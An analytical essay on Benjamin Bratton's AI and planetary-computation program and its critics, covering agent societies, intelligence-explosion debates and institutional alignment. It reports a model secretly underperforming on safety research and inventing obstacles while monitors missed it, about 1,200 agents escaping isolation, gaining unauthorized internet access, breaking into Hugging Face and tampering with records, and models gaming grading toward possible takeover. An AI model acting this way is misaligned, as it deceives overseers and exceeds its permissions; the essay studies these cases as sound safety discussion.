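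A harder case came on 4 November 2026, when OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI said that on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10% when described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, but it found that the weaker work was associated with the model's ethical doubts and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

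Some of this fits Bratton's argument. The model's doubts resemble human scruples, but the company had not asked for the hidden poor work, so the model was only partly a mirror. OpenAI also says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, openly refusing would arguably have been right. Accepting such refusals would be close to what Bratton means by culture adjusting to what AI reveals.

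But the model didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. Staff had to notice and measure the behaviour before anyone could argue about it, so the "lower case" work came first. The case also suggests that people should take a machine's objection seriously when it is made openly and they can examine the reasons, a condition Bratton leaves out of two-way alignment. If the model just does the job badly, people have no stated objection to consider.

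The finding is more troubling for the idea of an epistemic overhang. Bratton hopes that AI will discover things people couldn't have found alone, and research is where OpenAI's model fell short. The figures are for coding tasks, but they suggest that the quality of a model's work can depend on what it thinks the research is for. Scientists who can't follow a machine's work would have trouble telling whether it had reached a real limit of knowledge or made a poor effort. They would need more technical alignment before they could safely let its findings change their culture.

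### Planetary computation and its critics

Critics in the humanities worry instead about Bratton's picture of the planet. Storey (2025), in *Encountering the Biomachinic Planet*, accepts much of it. He agrees that people know the condition of the Earth as a whole only through satellites, sensors and models, and he cites Bratton on the "accidental megastructure" that these form. But he objects that once the planet appears as a set of data, it begins to look like a machine, and people then expect to be able to program it.

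Storey thinks this hides how patchy the data is. The historian Paul Edwards uses the term "data friction" for the cost and difficulty of gathering records and making them fit together. Local differences also tend to disappear when engineers standardise measurements so that a system can grow. Storey prefers the view of the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak, who writes that people inhabit the planet although it belongs to "another system" beyond their control. He adds that computing uses large amounts of energy and minerals, so the equipment that measures environmental damage also contributes to it.

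The journal's writers have answers to some of this. In the program's founding essay, Bratton grants that every model is reductive and compares models to maps, which are useful because they leave things out. He has also written about the mining that computers require, and Storey quotes him on it. Moynihan is wary of control too. He recounts the philosopher Johann Fichte's 1799 prediction that scientists would one day foresee and prevent every disaster, then notes that the same science that can forecast hurricanes also produced the hydrogen bomb.

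Storey's most sweeping claim, taken from Sergio Rubin and Michel Crucifix, is that no computer can simulate the Earth's full complexity. Even if that is true, it does little to weaken Bratton's main example, because a climate model can get the warming about right without reproducing every forest and current.

But the comparison with maps doesn't answer the objection about power, because someone chooses what a map leaves out, and the people who live in the blank areas may not get a say. In "After Alignment", Bratton criticises one of the usual protections, European regulators' focus on data about individual citizens, which he considers "probably the wrong lens" for problems on the scale of a planet.

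In *Vectoral Agents*, Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025) explain why the idea of the individual is hard to abandon. They share Bratton's doubts about the self-determined person in full control of their tools, and quote *The Stack* in support. But courts still send individuals to prison, and employers still pay individuals for what they supposedly achieved by their own effort. Meanwhile, algorithms sort the same people as data points, often without treating them as persons at all. The two editors therefore want to study both kinds of power together. Bratton's planetary view helps show the second kind, but people whom such a system sorts wrongly still need a way to appeal. Data rights, which he thinks regulators emphasize too much, are one way to provide it.

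## The Agentworld issue and the dispute over an intelligence explosion

In the summer of 2026 the journal turned from the planet's sensors and models to AI agents. Bratton's sixty-page brief for the special issue, *Agentworld*, starts from a world of 8 billion people and 800 billion to a trillion agents with roughly human-level minds. He asks what "society" would mean at that ratio. Anthropologists usually describe a culture after it has settled, but he wants to develop the concepts for this one before it settles. He calls this "preemptive anthropology" and says it isn't prediction, although he draws policy conclusions from it.

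### Agents behind a mask

Bratton describes an agent as a bundle of separable parts, including a trained model, a persona, memory, skills, permissions and a "harness", the software that connects the model to tools and files. Users meet a single character because people know how to deal with one. Bratton compares this character to the shape of humanoid robots, which may succeed partly because factories and homes already suit a body with two legs and two hands. The agent forms when a session begins, and there is no fixed individual behind the character. Agents can also trade parts such as memories and skills, as if animals could share organs.

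He thinks some alignment teams rely too heavily on a model's persona. They try to give the model a good character and expect good actions to follow, but the processes behind the persona can produce behavior that doesn't match it. Many alignment researchers would agree but draw a more cautious lesson than he does. If an agent's friendly manner is poor evidence of what it will do, people have more reason to test the agent before giving it access to their bank accounts.

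Each of the brief's ten parts opens with a scenario. In one, machines overtake people in mental work, as they did in physical work around 1900 in Western Europe and the United States, while birth rates fall in rich countries. People still set values and oversee the system, but machines do most of the thinking. In another, agents soon make up most users of human languages, and people pick up the terms that agents coin. Antikythera has already had a group of agents write a glossary of their own condition. One entry is "session-death", the complete break between sessions. Bratton grants that the glossary doesn't prove that the agents experience anything.

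The scenario about language also includes a backlash against agents, which Bratton calls "artificial xenophobia" and likens to hostility towards immigrants. He suggests that some people project their own hostility onto AI and then conclude that they must destroy it first. That may be true of some people, but their motives have no bearing on whether a takeover is likely.

One page of the brief contains only the slogan "P(weird) = high, P(doom) = low". "P(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Bratton gives no number for either probability. A world could be weird for ten years and then suffer a catastrophe, so a high P(weird) does not support a low P(doom). Any support for a low P(doom) has to come from the brief's last part, which draws heavily on an article he co-wrote for the journal *Science*.

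The special issue doesn't seem to have come out by early December 2026, although Antikythera promised a first selection of papers for the autumn. The last dated announcement is the open call of 25 June. A version of Antikythera's home page that lists an item marked October 2026 still referred to the issue in the future tense. In September, Bratton and Poliks gave a double lecture in San Francisco, listed as Antikythera's *Agentworld x The Superdark Factory*, and the journal published the paper on companies without people. It is unclear whether that paper will be in the issue.

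### The case for a social explosion

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion as starting when a machine can design a better machine, which then designs an even better one. In the March 2026 *Science* article, Evans and colleagues argue that the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, a single giant mind improving itself, is "almost certainly wrong".

They argue that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Language models learn from the written record of this social life. The three men therefore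 expect the next leap in intelligence, like the major evolutionary transitions before it, to come from many minds working together, most of them artificial. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

Developers mostly align models through human feedback, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents and propose "institutional alignment", in which roles, rules and mutual oversight keep agents in check. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. People would hold some of the roles.

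The history is a weaker guide than it looks, because early humans couldn't redesign their brains and could only become more capable quickly by organising themselves better. AI developers can improve the organisation and the "brain" at the same time. In the brief, Bratton calls the single-mind scenario a "category error" because it has no precedent in evolution, but no earlier species could redesign its own brain in a few months.

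### Debates inside a single model

Part of the evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas wrote with three others. The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to four ordinary chat models and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count signs of conversation in the chains of thought, such as asking and answering a question, or setting one viewpoint against another.

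The reasoning models' text looked much more like a discussion. After the team adjusted for length, the share of chains of thought containing questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart, the gap was 46 points.

To test whether the conversation helps, the team altered a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a number puzzle. (Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern reduced the conversation, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%.

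That lopsided result suggests that the model didn't normally depend much on talking to itself to perform well, even though doing more of it helped. The boosted model also checked its answers almost six more times per puzzle, which is useful in a game of trial and error. Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis attributes most of the gain to something other than checking and similar strategies, but it can't rule out unmeasured causes.

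The team also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning began to appear in its reasoning. A copy first trained on sample dialogues learned faster, reaching 38% after 40 steps, compared with 28% for a copy first trained on monologues with the same correct answers. The version without this initial training eventually caught up. In a small Llama model, the gap between dialogue and monologue training was larger, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps.

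This is good evidence that something like internal debate can help small models learn to solve puzzles. Evans and colleagues go further, writing that the conversation "causally accounts for" reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. But the experiments that could show causation used small models on simple tasks, and the evidence for the large models is correlational. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. Bratton himself warns in the brief that the reasoning a model displays is not a transcript of what happens inside it.

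The study also weakens the distinction between a single giant mind and a society, on which the *Science* article depends. If one model can hold the whole debate, a single giant mind could contain a society, and one company could own that mind.

### From institutions to diffusionism

The *Science* article calls for oversight by governments as well as among agents. In the brief, Bratton adds diffusionism, his view that AI and society will adapt to each other best if capable AI spreads widely and quickly. He lectured on diffusionism in San Francisco in March 2026 as part of Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade*. The programme's summary of the lecture describes the long-term effect of cheap, widespread general intelligence as "overwhelmingly positive, yet disruptive", and presents it as a challenge to concentrated power.

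In the brief he argues that two-way alignment comes from "deep and rapid diffusion rather than pre-coordination from above". He doubts that anyone can plan the process in advance, because law, medicine and teaching will absorb the same AI at different speeds and with different failures. A table lists shifts that he expects or recommends, including from "humans in charge" to "omnidirectional delegation", and from preventing problems by modelling them to finding them "by encountering them".

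Bratton's support for rapid diffusion is in tension with his own account of institutions. He accepts that human institutions change more slowly than AI models, and that agents may act too fast for people to check each decision. Institutional alignment needs working courts, auditors and rules before agents depend on them, but with rapid diffusion, agents may spread before these are ready. Bratton could answer that nobody can design good institutions for agents without seeing how people use them, but this supports starting early on a small scale more strongly than it supports spreading everything quickly.

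### Can AI speed up its own development inside one laboratory?

The main challenge to the social picture comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research and produce better systems, which then do still more. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. The result would be a society of agents rather than a single mind, as in the social picture, but it would be inside one company and have much less of the contact with human culture that Evans and colleagues expect to shape such a society.

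Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than research effort grows, and progress slows. Progress continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

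The estimates come from limited historical data, and other obstacles may well prevent an explosion. Researchers need not only ideas but also computing power for experiments. If those experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the available data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level an explosion would require.

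They also report Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but the rise is steep. The estimate measures the share of work AI did, not how much faster research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up, so the speed-up depends heavily on the last and hardest tasks.

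Bratton's best reply is that an agent's abilities depend on its harness and on the people and organisations around it, which improve through use rather than training. He adds that growth in cities, companies and other collectives slows as they become harder to coordinate. Some skills do need slow feedback from the world, and Chan and colleagues give biology as an example. But a laboratory can improve its own harnesses too, and AI research gives quick feedback because an agent can change code and see whether the model improves. The slowing Bratton describes was also found in measures such as the variety of jobs in a city, which are weak evidence about the returns to software research.

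Experts disagree about the prospect of an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Because 182 people were invited and only 25 were interviewed, the sample may lean towards those already interested in the question. On present evidence, an explosion inside one laboratory is uncertain but plausible, and the claim that intelligence is social gives little reason to dismiss it.

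### Do institutions make agents safer?

Evans and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that aligning each agent separately isn't enough. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, using five versions of Anthropic's Claude. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

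Teams of one manager and eight coders usually chose worse than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, building a news recommender that had to weigh misinformation against page views, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

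The team traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological effect in which bystanders each leave an emergency to someone else. Coders kept to their own modules. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients or fix the problem if they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap, although the link was weaker for the recommender.

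The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Averaged across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Having coders review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole project.

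The finding partly supports institutional alignment, because changing the agents' roles changed the result even though every agent in a team ran on the same model. But the *Science* article relies on agents checking one another, which was among the measures that did not reliably help in this study. Clear authority in one place worked better. Debate may be more useful for a number puzzle, where the model can verify the answer, than for a choice between lives and money.

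Evans and colleagues could reply that a peer who reviews one module is a poor substitute for an outside auditor. Another experiment in the same study gives them some support. Teams writing consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, did better with an ethics lead outside the usual chain of command. Bratton also warns that agents built on the same model can fail in the same way, and mutual review might work better among different models.

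Even so, Srinivasan and colleagues compared the teams with a well-behaved single agent, and the best remedies mostly brought teams back to about that level. Every agent was also cooperative. An untrustworthy safety lead would have had the authority to make things worse.

Agents can also organise themselves to break rules. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation, but coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. They had formed a society with no institution to restrain it. An AI auditor could join such a group as easily as stop it, so institutional alignment still depends on technical work to make at least some agents trustworthy.

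### Is fast diffusion safe?

Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the grading. If so, relying on problems to show up in use could fail badly. Users can report an agent that books the wrong flight, but they may never notice one that has learned to look helpful without being helpful. Nobody could correct the mistake after a successful takeover.

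In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are closer to Bratton on one point. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They call for institutional reform rather than leaving society to adapt as it goes, and describe resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, as the most neglected defence.

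Christiano's worry applies even if institutions change slowly. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but a dangerous model inside a laboratory doesn't have to wait for hospitals. The case for resilience applies here too. To take power, such a model would still have to act through computers, money and people, so stronger defences in all of them would make a takeover harder even if alignment fails. The two positions therefore support some of the same precautions, although someone who expects a takeover within three years will doubt that reform can come in time.

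The best argument for diffusion is that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is also dangerous. Chan and colleagues fear that an explosion could let one company or state escape all checks on its power, and they accept that spreading capabilities could help preserve those checks. But cheap public models won't have that effect if companies keep much stronger ones for themselves. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Their most common reason was that releasing such systems would help competitors, though others thought the need for revenue would force companies to sell them.

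The risks of diffusion also differ by field. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, AI can speed up defence as well as attack. A virus, by contrast, spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Rapid diffusion is easier to justify for a scheduling agent, whose mistakes people can notice and repair quickly, than for a model that could help someone design a pathogen.
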